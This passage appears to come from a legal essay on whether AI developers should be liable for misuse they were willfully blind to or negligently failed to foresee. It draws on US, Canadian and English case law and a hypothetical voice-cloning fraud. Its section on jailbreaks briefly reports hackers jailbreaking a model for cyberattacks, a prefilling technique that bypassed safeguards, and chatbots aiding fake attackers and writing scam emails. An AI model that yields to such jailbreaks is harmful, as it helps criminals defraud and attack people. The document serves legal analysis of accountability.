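This is strong evidence of avoidance, but the evidence of belief is less direct. Nobody produced a note in which Sham said a patent was likely, so the jury had to infer his belief from the design's value and from the secrecy itself. The inference is fair because people rarely hide harmless facts from a lawyer they hired to find them.

The jurors never heard the two requirements, because the trial judge had given them a looser standard. Pentalpha had not challenged the instructions in the appeals court, so the justices asked only whether a jury could have reached the same verdict under the correct standard. They decided that it could, and upheld the verdict even though the jurors had applied a lower standard than the one the Court announced. Justice Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell* 35 years earlier, was the only dissenter. He would have sent the case back, and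 he still thought that judges should not replace a statute's requirement of knowledge with something else. He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary, since jurors can often infer actual knowledge from the same facts.

The voice-copying company looks much like Pentalpha on the second requirement, because the manager told the engineer not to check the accounts and the company stopped keeping the recordings. The first requirement is harder to meet. Three letters from banks show that callers are using copied voices, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the manager herself thought it highly probable that her customers were responsible. An email containing the line "if we look, we'll have to close half of these accounts" would be strong evidence that she did.

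People do leave evidence of this kind. Simons describes a securities fraud case in which Goffer and Kimelman were recruiting a third man. Goffer told the recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where his stock tips came from, because he could then truthfully tell the government that he didn't know. Kimelman joked that the source was a man fixing a pothole. When Kimelman later claimed not to have known about the source, an appeals court held that the jury was entitled to hear the willful blindness instruction.

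### A substitute for knowledge only

The Supreme Court of Canada considered the doctrine a year before *Global-Tech*, in the murder case *R v Briscoe* (2010). The trial judge acquitted Briscoe after finding that he neither intended the victim's murder nor knew it would happen. The judge did not ask whether Briscoe had been willfully blind. As vLex's *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010) records, the Supreme Court held that this omission was an error and upheld an order for a new trial.

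*Briscoe* matters for facilitated misuse because the accused had allegedly helped someone else commit a crime. According to York University's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010), Justice Louise Charron explained that a helper must know the main offender intends to commit the crime. Willful blindness can replace that knowledge.

Charron also limited the doctrine, writing that willful blindness "does not define the *mens rea* required for particular offences" (quoted in O'Connell, 2017, *Sentencing*). It imputes knowledge to someone who is suspicious enough to see the need for further inquiries and deliberately chooses not to make them. A prosecutor can therefore use it wherever an offence requires knowledge, but recklessness is still not enough for such an offence.

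The Canadian wording is looser than the American because it doesn't mention high probability and seems to require no active step beyond a decision not to ask. The Territorial Court of Yukon restated the rule in *R. v. Williams* (2026) as requiring a "strong suspicion" and a wish to be able to deny the truth. The defendant had a plastic bin with cocaine in it. The prosecution had to prove that she knew the bin held an illegal drug, and not some other kind of contraband, or was willfully blind to that fact. This requirement helps prevent the outcome that worries Greco, in which the driver could be guilty of whatever turns up in the car.

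Someone who wants a high bar for finding AI developers willfully blind would do best to combine the two requirements from *Global-Tech* with the limit on their use from *Briscoe*.

### Are the willfully blind as blameworthy as those who know?

If willful blindness is not knowledge, courts need a reason to punish it as if it were. The usual reason is the *equal culpability thesis*, which holds that a person who deliberately avoids knowing something is as blameworthy as a person who knows it. Alito called this the doctrine's traditional rationale.

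The thesis is most convincing when ignorance makes no difference to what the person would have done. One courier opens the suitcase, sees the drugs and carries it across the border. Another thinks it probably contains drugs, asks the owner not to tell him, and carries it across too. If the second courier would have carried it even knowing what was inside, his ignorance only gave him a defence.

Simons argues that someone who is almost certain that a package contains drugs is normally more blameworthy than someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance, because the first person is willing to take a greater risk of doing wrong. A willfully blind person is less certain than a person who knows, but has a bad reason for staying uncertain. Simons therefore describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive, and thinks the motive can make the willfully blind person as blameworthy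 as the one who knows.

Yaffe (2018) defends the thesis with a formal model in *The Point of Mens Rea*. On his account, knowledge matters because acting with it shows how little weight a person gives to other people's interests. In the model, a person who fails to inquire shows exactly the same disregard. This result holds if the inquiry would sometimes miss a crime, but not if it would sometimes report a crime that isn't there.

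The reason is probably that a refusal to check suggests different things depending on whether the check can harm honest customers. If a check is free and never accuses an honest customer, a manager who refuses it gives up only the chance to stop when the answer is bad, which suggests that she would have carried on regardless. If the check also accuses honest customers, she might refuse it to avoid cutting them off. Software that looks for fraud nearly always flags some honest people, so a developer that declines to use it is not automatically as bad as one that knows about the fraud. It matters whether anyone there was actually thinking about those honest people when the developer declined.

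Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, are more doubtful that willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. They found only one explicit argument for the thesis, by Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce, who wrote that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. Husak and Callender reply that this shows only that the willfully ignorant are dishonest, and dishonest people are not all equally blameworthy. They suspend judgment because they lack a theory for measuring blame, but they suspect that many willfully ignorant defendants are less blameworthy than those who know. Their reason is that the typical willfully ignorant defendant is a courier with a minor role in someone else's drug business, whereas a drug lord can hardly be ignorant of what he sells.

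That reason for leniency doesn't apply well to a technology company. The manager of the voice-copying service has a minor role in the fraud, but she runs the service that makes it possible and decides what her staff may look at.

Their second, more serious objection is that even if the thesis is true, it can't justify a conviction under a statute that requires knowledge, because the principle of legality forbids punishment without a law. An assassin who misses may be just as wicked as one who hits, but no court would convict him of homicide because he is the moral equivalent of a killer. Convicting an ignorant person because he is the moral equivalent of someone who knows relies on the same kind of reasoning by analogy.

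This objection is essentially Lucchesi's complaint that Brazilian judges have no power to create a category between dolo (intent) and culpa (negligence). It is strongest when judges invent the rule. A legislature can write the threshold into the offence, as some in America have. Under a Minnesota environmental crimes statute cited by Simons, evidence that a person took "affirmative steps" to shield himself from relevant information can establish knowledge. A legislature could do the same for willfully blind AI developers, who would then have fair warning.

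### Why stop at high probability?

Husak and Callender also reject the idea that a willfully ignorant person must think the fact highly probable. In their example, a stranger offers two tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home, and tells them that one of the two suitcases is empty but not which. Both accept. Neither thinks it highly probable that his own suitcase contains drugs, yet the tourist with the drugs seems just as willfully ignorant as he would have been with a single suspicious suitcase. Husak and Callender would judge him the same way if there were three tourists and two empty suitcases, even though each tourist would then think that his own was probably empty.

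Supporters of this view would replace the requirement of high probability with three conditions. The person must have good reason for the suspicion, have a quick and reliable way to check it, and stay ignorant to have a defence if caught.

The example is persuasive for tourists but causes trouble for large companies. A developer with a million customers is in the position of a tourist facing a million suitcases, nearly all of them innocent. It has good reason to suspect that some customers are criminals, and it can often check any one of them quickly. Without a probability requirement, the developer's motive would have to do almost all the work of separating guilty companies from innocent ones, and motive is the hardest of the three conditions to prove. This is a good reason to keep the requirement for developers, even if it lets an occasional tourist escape. (Whether the belief must concern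 a particular customer is a separate problem.)

The philosopher Alexander Sarch accepts the thesis only in a restricted form. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), he argues that the broad version used by many courts covers too many people, and he bases his own version on a duty of reasonable investigation. As Simons reports, Sarch would require proof that the defendant suspected the truth and then breached a duty to find out before acting. This duty supplements the requirement of suspicion, whereas the duty in the Spanish passage that Weber quoted replaces it.

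One of Sarch's examples, which Simons also reports, resembles the situation of an AI company. A drug manufacturer declines to study a risk to a small number of patients because the delay would keep a valuable drug from many others. Even if this decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the manufacturer is less blameworthy than one that sells the drug knowing that those few patients will suffer severe harm. An AI developer might offer the same defence for not delaying a useful product to test it for misuse. That defence would be far less convincing from the voice-copying company, because its check would have taken one afternoon and delayed nothing.

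But Sarch's work also contains the best argument against "nothing less". In *Beyond Willful Ignorance* he argues that if courts accept willful ignorance in place of knowledge because it is as blameworthy, they should also accept some reckless ignorance that is equally blameworthy. He has in mind lawyers and accountants who recklessly remain ignorant of their clients' fraud without consciously trying to.

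If blame is the only reason for the doctrine, it is hard to see what is wrong with this. A manager who never reads the banks' letters because she senses they will be unpleasant may be as blameworthy as one who orders the engineer not to look. The equal culpability thesis therefore can't justify the two *Global-Tech* requirements by itself. Supporters of a high bar also need the argument from legality, or the practical argument that deliberate avoidance is a more definite thing to prove than ignorance as bad as knowledge.

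### Can anyone apply the test?

The practical argument works only if courts can apply the test, and Simons doubts that they can. He endorses the willful blindness doctrine in principle, but after researching hundreds of recent cases he concluded that courts should narrow it considerably or, better, stop using it until research shows that people can apply it accurately.

Simons's most worrying evidence comes from experiments in which ordinary people applied the *Model Penal Code*'s mental states to short stories. They could reliably tell purpose from knowledge, recklessness from negligence, and negligence from innocence, but not knowledge from recklessness. Willful blindness lies between those last two, so jurors may be worst at drawing the line on which the high bar depends. The experiments did not test willful blindness, and Simons wants researchers to do that next.

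Judges often don't explain the standard clearly to jurors. Simons found that courts usually tell jurors that negligence is not enough, but many don't tell them that recklessness is not enough either, even since *Global-Tech*. They almost never define "high probability". He thinks the Code's drafters meant more than 50 percent, but doubts that most judges realise this. Appeals courts often find mistakes in the instructions but almost never reverse the conviction, usually because they think there was enough evidence of actual knowledge.

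The American defence lawyers' association NACDL complains that prosecutors typically ask for the instruction when their evidence of knowledge is weak, and that it invites jurors to convict for negligence or recklessness. The association represents one side, but its complaint closely matches what Ragués i Vallès found in Spain. Because professional judges decided the Spanish cases, better jury instructions would not solve the whole problem.

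Simons suggests a narrower rule for courts that feel bound to keep the doctrine. The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant chose not to investigate in order to avoid legal liability, or at least for some other highly culpable reason. Two federal appeals courts already seem to require a motive of avoiding liability. Without a motive requirement, Simons notes, the *Global-Tech* formula would cover a person who didn't look because looking was physically dangerous, and perhaps a lawyer whose professional duties kept her from investigating a client.

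The narrower rule would protect an AI developer that leaves its customers' conversations unread out of respect for their privacy, even if it suspects that some contain crimes. It would also encourage companies to describe every decision not to look as a privacy decision. A court would need to compare that explanation with the company's other conduct. A developer that reads conversations to improve its products but not to look for fraud would have trouble claiming privacy as its reason.

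### Tools with many uses

Makers of general-purpose tools have another reason to want a demanding standard. Any company with enough customers can be certain that some of them are criminals. If that certainty counted as knowledge of their crimes, the company would be guilty because of its size, and it could protect itself only by watching everyone or by closing. Three recent Supreme Court decisions, all in civil cases that did not involve AI, show that American judges are reluctant to accept that result.

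The first was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A family sued several social media companies after an Islamic State gunman killed their relative in a Turkish nightclub. They relied on a statute that allows damages against anyone who aids and abets terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies had hosted the group's posts and recommended them through their algorithms. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises the holding as requiring "a conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" for aiding and abetting. The family had not alleged that the companies gave the group's posts any special treatment, and the link between the platforms and this attack was weak.

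In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Court in Mexico's case had "little doubt" that dealers made some illegal sales and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or could even find out, which dealers supplied the cartels. Indifference to the illegal sales was not enough to make the manufacturers liable.

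The *Cox* case went furthest. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to share music illegally. Sony said that in that time Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but an appeals court later ordered a new decision on the amount.

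On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable on this basis only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe and does too little to stop them.

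The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026), says the ruling could affect generative AI services. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so a copyright owner who sued its developer over users' infringement would probably have to prove inducement. However, the ruling interprets copyright law and does not decide what a criminal fraud statute requires.

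### When knowledge itself is not enough

*Cox* shows the limit of willful blindness. If a company that actually knows is not liable, treating a deliberately ignorant one as though it knew does not make it liable either. The same is true under any law that requires purpose, since the voice-copying manager may have avoided the evidence only to keep the subscription fees.

This also casts doubt on the *Aimster* decision of 2003, in which an appeals court refused to let a file-swapping service rely on deliberate ignorance. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads Thomas's opinion as apparently rejecting the older standard of knowledge plus a material contribution to the infringement. If he is right, a copyright owner can no longer win by proving knowledge, and so can't win by proving blindness instead. *Global-Tech* still stands because patent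 law made Pentalpha liable only if it actively encouraged the retailers' sales and knew that those sales infringed a patent, and blindness met only the knowledge requirement.

Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She wrote that the rule would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who announces that a competitor cut him off after years of piracy. She would have let copyright owners rely on ordinary aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help the wrongdoer. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge, for instance when someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it.

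Even this more generous approach may not cover the willfully blind. Sotomayor's inference requires knowing that the harm is certain or substantially certain, while the *Global-Tech* test requires only believing that a fact is highly probable. But she relied heavily on Cox's inability to learn who in a household was sharing music. The voice-copying company could have learned much more about its customers by letting an engineer look. Because it created its own ignorance, the case for treating that ignorance as knowledge is stronger than it was for Cox.

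People who favour a threshold like Brazil's should be careful about citing *Cox* in support. They think deliberate blindness should count as much as knowledge, but under *Cox* neither is enough for liability without inducement or a tailored service. Without one of those, the decision protects even a provider that knows exactly what its customers are doing.

### The victim who wants his money back

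The obvious objection to a high bar is that it leaves victims without compensation. The father in the voice-copying case lost his savings, the fraudster has probably disappeared, and the company can say that nobody there thought this kind of fraud highly probable. It seems unfair for him to bear the loss because he can't prove what a manager was thinking.

The best reply is that he shouldn't have to prove it, because he can sue the company for negligence instead. The company might then have to compensate him without a court finding that it knowingly helped a fraudster.

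Keeping the two claims apart also protects the criminal test. If victims can get compensation only by proving knowledge, a sympathetic judge has a reason to find knowledge on weak evidence, and lawyers can then cite the decision against defendants who face prison. Kennedy made the related argument in *Global-Tech* that even if equal blame justifies equal punishment, this has no force in patent law, which exists to promote useful inventions and not to punish the wicked. A negligence claim doesn't need the equal culpability thesis either, because a company can be negligent without being treated as having known.

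But this reply works only if negligence law gives victims a claim they can win. The family in *Taamneh* sued under a statute that required knowing assistance, so a merely careless platform would not have been liable to them under it. After *Cox*, a provider isn't liable for contributing to copyright infringement merely because it carelessly failed to prevent it. The father might also lose if a court decided that the company owed no duty of care to a man who had never been its customer. Anyone who defends the high bar by pointing to negligence should therefore be willing to support a negligence claim that someone like him could win.

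## The view that developers should answer for what they should have known

People who want a high bar for willful blindness treat the father's negligence claim as a fallback, but others would make negligence the main rule. They think an AI developer should be liable for misuse it facilitated if a reasonable developer in its position would have known about the misuse and prevented it, regardless of what its own staff suspected. This makes constructive knowledge the fault element. The view is most plausible in civil law.

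Part of the argument is that developers are experts and should be judged as experts. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) want courts to hold AI companies to the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent expert in the field. They draw on American product liability law, under which a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal", so a company that skips the tests can't plead ignorance of what they would have shown. In 1973 a federal appeals court applied the same idea to asbestos manufacturers, holding them to the knowledge and skill of an expert.

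The developer also has most of the evidence. The father didn't know about the banks' letters and couldn't inspect the company's accounts, while the company had the letters, the accounts and an engineer willing to look. If the aim is to prevent the next fraud and the fraudster has vanished, the company is the obvious party to hold responsible. A damages award repays the father and gives the company a reason to look next time.

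Supporters can add that the test for willful blindness doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be. Suppose the developer of a biology model thinks there is a 5 percent chance that one of its customers is making a weapon, and refuses to check. The developer isn't willfully blind, because 5 percent isn't a high probability, but most people would still call the refusal appallingly careless.

Negligence law can take the size of the harm into account. Under the American judge Learned Hand's formula, a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose the engineer's afternoon would cost the voice-copying company $1,000, including the cost of wrongly suspending a few honest customers, and has a one in ten chance of stopping a $40,000 theft. The expected loss is $4,000, so the company should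 run the check. The formula wouldn't require the company to check all 200,000 of its accounts by hand if doing so would cost $2 million and stop twenty such thefts, worth $800,000.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) expects developers to exploit this reasoning by claiming that the benefits of AI, perhaps including a cure for cancer, outweigh even large risks. Krook finds the claim too utilitarian for the law, and notes that several AI chief executives have themselves predicted that AI may end the world. A simpler answer is that the formula compares the harm with the burden of the precaution, not with the value of the whole product, and checking fifty accounts would not delay a cure for cancer.

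### What the father would have to prove

To win a negligence claim, the father must show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused him a foreseeable kind of loss.

The father's biggest problem is probably showing that the company owed him a duty of care. Krook, who works mainly with English law, says developers owe a duty to their customers as professionals, and may owe one to others, including the general public. The leading case, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), requires reasonable care towards "neighbours", the people whom one's conduct closely affects. A company that sells copies of human voices can easily foresee that people who hear and believe them might be harmed. But courts are slower to find a duty when a third party does the harm on purpose, and slower still when the loss is purely financial, as the father's is.

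American courts are also cautious when the harm comes from words. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, discuss two cases with different outcomes. In one, a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for depicting a deadly mushroom as edible. In the other, a California court allowed a student's claim against the former employers of a school administrator who had sexually assaulted her. The employers had given him misleadingly positive references, which helped him get the job. The second case is closer to the father's, because the people who wrote the references did not know the student and someone else attacked her. However, those employers had made misleading statements, whereas the voice-copying company only failed to check.

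If there is a duty, the next question is what a careful developer would have done. Krook explains that English courts generally do not find professionals negligent for following a practice approved by a responsible body of colleagues, but the practice must stand up to logical scrutiny. American law has a similar limit. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did without them. He wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Mukherjee and Chang think a developer that ignores its own safety logs is in a worse position than those owners, because it already has the warning, while the owners had only failed to obtain the means of getting one.

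The father can show foreseeability more easily than many victims can, because the banks had described almost exactly what later happened to him. Where no one has complained, a claimant can look to the developer's own tests. Krook mentions internal testing, audits and red-teaming (paying people to attack a system to find its weaknesses) as evidence that the developer knew about certain crimes. Published tests of other chatbots also make it hard for the developer of a similar product to call such misuse unforeseeable. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violent attacks, and eight of the ten chatbots they tried gave help in more than half of their responses. Reuters journalists got the chatbot Grok to write a scam email aimed at elderly people.

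Krook conflates whether developers reasonably foresaw the crime with whether they were "reckless" about it. A company whose testers found a problem knows of the risk, so it may well be reckless if it releases the product without fixing the problem, while a company that never tested may be only negligent. Red-team reports therefore often prove more than a negligence claim requires, which is one reason a company might prefer not to have them.

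Negligence can occasionally support a criminal charge as well. Krook quotes a 1925 English case that required "such disregard for the life and safety of others" as to deserve punishment. A developer that ignored warnings about weapons might meet that standard, but one that ignored warnings about bank fraud probably would not. The common law is also reluctant to punish people for failing to act, though it makes an exception for some people who could have controlled the offender, such as a passenger who could have stopped a dangerous driver. Krook doubts that an AI developer is comparable to that passenger. But a company that runs the service on its own computers and can close an account at any moment seems fairly comparable, and certainly more so than one that has published its model for anyone to download.

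### When a jailbreak breaks the chain of causation

The father must also show that the company's carelessness made a difference. In his case the fraudster had one of the fifty busiest accounts, so the engineer would probably have found him. But the company had stopped keeping the recordings she needed. If the law requires the victim to prove exactly what a check would have revealed, a company can reduce its legal risk by destroying the material it would have checked.

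Even when carelessness made a difference, a defendant can argue that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. For AI developers, the most likely example is a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to defeat a model's safeguards. The developer would say it built a model that refuses to help criminals, and the harm is entirely the fault of the person who got around the refusal.

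Krook would accept this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and perhaps also that its safeguards were adequate. Otherwise a company could install weak safeguards and blame anyone who bypassed them.

The requirement to identify the user is hard to justify. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had jailbroken its model Claude and used it to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Whether those hackers broke the chain of causation depends on how hard they had to work and how good the safeguards were, not on whether Anthropic could name them.

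Henderson and colleagues say that the more a person alters a system, whether by elaborate prompting or further training, the more sense it makes to hold that person liable instead of the developer. In their example, someone finds an elaborate way to make a chatbot produce abuse, gives it a script to improvise from, and connects it to social media to bully vulnerable people. But they add that someone suing for negligence could still argue that reasonable precautions would have prevented the manipulation.

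This last point weakens the defence considerably. Safeguards exist to stop people who want to misuse the model, and courts don't usually excuse a careless defendant because someone else committed the act it should have guarded against. Developers also know that people will keep finding jailbreaks. Krook cites work by the research group FAR.AI, which got past the safeguards of leading models by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it.

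A careful developer whose safeguards fail against an ingenious attack still has a good defence, though a different one. It can argue that it took reasonable care, which doesn't require perfect security. The court would then judge what the developer did, which the developer can control, rather than how clever the attacker was. The voice-copying company could not use either argument, because the fraudster used the service in the ordinary way.

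### What a developer learns from its training data

Mukherjee and Chang would attribute more knowledge to developers than most do. They look for two kinds of foresight in the AI system itself. The first is "embedded knowledge" in the training data, the text from which a language model learns. This text normally includes many documents about law, privacy and known dangers, and they say that a developer who trains a system on data reflecting known risks can't later claim to be ignorant of them. They leave the exact limits to the courts. The second is the risk assessments that a system produces as it runs, such as confidence scores and logged warnings that a request may break the rules.

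The claim about training data is too broad. The training data for a large model can include a substantial part of the public internet, so its developer would have constructive knowledge of nearly every danger anyone has written about. Every large developer would fail this standard in the same way, so it can't separate careful companies from careless ones. Mukherjee and Chang call training "functionally a form of research", but researchers look at their results, and no one at the company reads all of the billions of pages used to train a model.

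They also compare the developer to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect. But a clinical trial tests the company's own product, while an article about voice fraud in a training set doesn't show how customers are using the developer's service. If the danger is well known, a reasonable expert would have known about it anyway, so the victim doesn't need the training data as proof. The rule might also encourage developers to remove descriptions of dangers from the data to look ignorant. That could make a model safer if the text explains how to make a weapon, but removing advice on how to spot fraud could make it worse at recognising trouble.

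The argument about logs is much better. If the voice-copying service had automatically flagged the fraudster's account as probable impersonation, the warning would have been about this specific customer and misuse, and a court could reasonably ask why nobody read it. Mukherjee and Chang treat such records as evidence of what a reasonable developer with the same tool would have foreseen, much as earlier courts used the internal risk studies of car makers and drug companies.

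An unread warning does not give a developer actual knowledge of misuse. If a system flags 10,000 accounts a day and nearly all of them are innocent, staff may have no practical way to find the guilty ones. The developer is negligent if a reasonable company would have sorted the warnings better or read the most serious ones, but not merely because the right answer was stored somewhere on its computers.

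### Five grades of knowledge

English judges have tried to mark out the ground between knowing and failing to find out. In *Baden v Société Générale* (1983), the liquidators of several investment funds sued a French bank. On a customer's instructions, the bank had moved about $4 million from a trust account to an ordinary account in Panama. The judge, Peter Gibson, held that the bank was not liable, because it had not known about the fraud. In his judgment he accepted a list of five mental states that counsel had proposed, which lawyers came to call the Baden scale. The manager of the voice-copying company could fall into any of them:

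1. **Actual knowledge.** An engineer shows her the fraudster's account and explains what he is doing with it.
2. **Wilfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious.** The banks' letters identify the account, and she tells her staff not to open it because she doesn't want to see what is there.
3. **Wilfully and recklessly failing to make the inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would make.** She suspects some of the fifty customers, but refuses the check because what they do is none of her business.
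4. **Knowing circumstances that would indicate the facts to an honest and reasonable person.** The letters contain enough detail to identify the account, but she honestly fails to make the connection.
5. **Knowing circumstances that would put an honest and reasonable person on inquiry.** The letters say only that fraudsters are using copied voices, and it honestly never occurs to her to look.

Justice Millett adopted the scale in *Agip (Africa) Ltd. v. Jackson* (1990). For civil liability, he treated the second and third grades as actual knowledge, and the fourth and fifth as normally constructive notice only. On this scale, the line between willful blindness and negligence falls between the third and fourth grades. Baughen, in *A Question of Causation*, draws the line in the same place because only the first three grades indicate dishonesty.

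Millett warned against applying the grades mechanically. If someone doesn't draw the obvious inference or ask the obvious question, he wrote, the court should ask "why not?" A person who never suspected anything, or who lost his suspicions for some foolish reason, is honest, but one who suspected and didn't ask because he didn't want to know or thought it none of his business is dishonest. Two managers could therefore read the same letters and do nothing, and only one of them would be dishonest.

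In this case, an officer of the oil company Agip diverted its money with forged payment orders. Jackson and Griffin, who supplied nominee companies to clients, passed more than $10 million through a series of these companies in under two years, mostly to a jewellery business in France. A letter had warned them about a possible fraud on Agip, but they never asked Agip about the payments. They may have thought they were only helping their clients to evade Tunisian currency controls. Millett found them "at best indifferent to the possibility of fraud" and held them liable.

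The US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech* is harder to satisfy than the third grade of the Baden scale. Millett found only that Jackson and Griffin must have realised there might be a fraud on Agip, not that they thought one highly probable. He also required no active step to avoid the truth beyond their failure to ask. The third grade therefore includes some people whom an American criminal court would call reckless. Someone who calls a developer "willfully blind" on the Baden scale may be alleging considerably less than an American prosecutor would have to prove.

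Constructive knowledge was not enough to make someone liable for assisting in a fraud. Millett saw no sense in requiring dishonesty from the main wrongdoer but only negligence from the helper. Constructive notice could be enough, however, in a claim against someone who had received trust property for his own benefit. That claim concerns who has the better right to the property, while the helper is liable for taking part in a fraud.

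This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hold careless developers liable as accomplices. It is less of a problem for the father, because his negligence claim is that the company breached its own duty, not that it took part in the fraud.

The scale has since fallen out of favour. In *Royal Brunei Airlines v Tan* (1995), the Privy Council wrote that it was "best forgotten" in cases about assisting a breach of trust. It said judges should ask whether the helper acted as an honest person would have done, given what he actually knew. The court thought that doubt comes in a "gradually darkening spectrum", which the word "knowingly" describes badly. The scale is still useful for distinguishing degrees of knowledge, as long as nobody expects real managers to stay in one category.

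### Does the law reward not looking?

A company that is liable only for what it knows has a reason not to find out. Henderson and colleagues argue that under any rule requiring at least recklessness, developers might avoid liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why". They worry that companies might build opaque systems so that no one can prove a guilty state of mind. The doctrine of willful blindness weakens this incentive, but only once someone at the company thinks misuse is highly probable. A company that sets itself up early enough to avoid learning about misuse may never reach that point.

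A negligence standard removes much more of the incentive to stay ignorant than an intent standard does, because ignorance is no defence if a reasonable developer would have looked. But a claimant has to prove what a reasonable developer would have known, and the company's own test results are often the best evidence. A company can therefore make a claim harder to prove by testing less or by not recording the results.

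Henderson and colleagues found a similar problem with human feedback, in which people rate or rewrite a model's answers so that the developer can train it to give better ones. Feedback reduces harmful answers but does not eliminate them, and it may also show that the developer knew the model could cause a particular kind of harm. A developer that tries to fix a fault may therefore look guiltier than one that never noticed it. Henderson and colleagues see the same pattern in Section 230, an American statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A company may keep its immunity if it passes on other people's text unchanged, but may lose it if it intervenes to make the text safer.

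The incentives depend on what the company does with what it learns.

| Rule | Tests, finds misuse and makes a reasonable fix | Tests, finds misuse and does nothing | Never tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Probably safe, but the records prove knowledge if the fix fails | Liable | Safe |
| Willful blindness counts as knowledge | The same | Liable | Liable only if it thought misuse highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it |
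| Negligence | Safe, and the records help to prove reasonable care | Liable | Liable if a reasonable developer would have tested |

The table assumes that the law imposes liability on a developer with the required state of mind, which not every law does. It also shows why the objection about records is weaker against a negligence rule than it first appears. Under a knowledge rule, evidence of testing mostly hurts the company. Under a negligence rule, it can help or hurt, and Henderson and colleagues accept that companies may still invest in prevention because doing so may count as reasonable care. A negligence rule is most likely to discourage record-keeping at a company that expects to find problems it doesn't intend to fix, though it's hard to sympathize with such a company.

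Honest companies could still be deterred from looking for faults and recording them. A large developer will always find more faults than it can fix at once, and a list of 300 known faults will look very bad in court if one that was left unfixed seriously harmed someone. Judges can let a jury draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company destroys evidence while a lawsuit is foreseeable, but this does little when the company never wrote the reports.

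Henderson and colleagues suggest two remedies for false statements by AI systems, though not for users' crimes. First, good-faith efforts to remove false speech should not make a developer liable if it would not otherwise be. Second, courts should judge a system's design by an objective standard, with a safe harbour for companies that follow the best practices for reducing harm. If those practices include feedback and testing, a company needs both to qualify.

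One obvious weakness of the safe harbour is that the industry may write the best practices itself. The tugboat case is a reason not to treat the industry's standards as final. Negligence liability can also encourage developers to protect themselves legally without making their systems safer. Henderson and colleagues expect some to put their effort into warnings that tell people not to trust the system. Such a warning may be a defence against a claim by a user who relied on a chatbot, but not against one by the father, who never saw the website and thought he was talking to his daughter.

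All these predictions come from reasoning about the rules. Henderson and colleagues don't measure how often lawyers have stopped an AI company from testing, or whether companies facing stricter liability keep worse records. Krook lists red-team reports and audits as possible evidence, which makes the fear reasonable but doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

### Experiments on chosen ignorance

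There is better evidence that individuals avoid inconvenient facts. The standard experiment comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007). *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* describes its simplest form, in which one participant chooses either $5 each, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the other participant.

In the version that tests ignorance, the person choosing knows that one option pays him $6 and the other $5, but not what the second participant would get. The $6 option might be bad for the second participant or good for both of them. Before choosing, he can find out which, privately and for free. IFLScience reports that around 44 percent of people in the original study chose not to find out.

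*Ignorance by choice* (2023), by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters gave people the information.

If the people who chose to look would have behaved the same way had the experimenters told them the facts, the whole drop of 15.6 points comes from the 40 percent who didn't look. Dividing 15.6 by 40 gives a rough estimate that 39 percent of those who didn't look would have acted generously if they had known.

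This supports the case for making people look, because many of them would behave better if they did. It offers less support for the equal culpability thesis, because many of these participants would apparently have chosen differently if they had known.

Not everyone who avoids information wants an excuse to be selfish. Vu and colleagues found evidence of excuse-seeking, but tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) report other motives as well in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*. So a judge who learns only that a manager declined some information can't be sure why.

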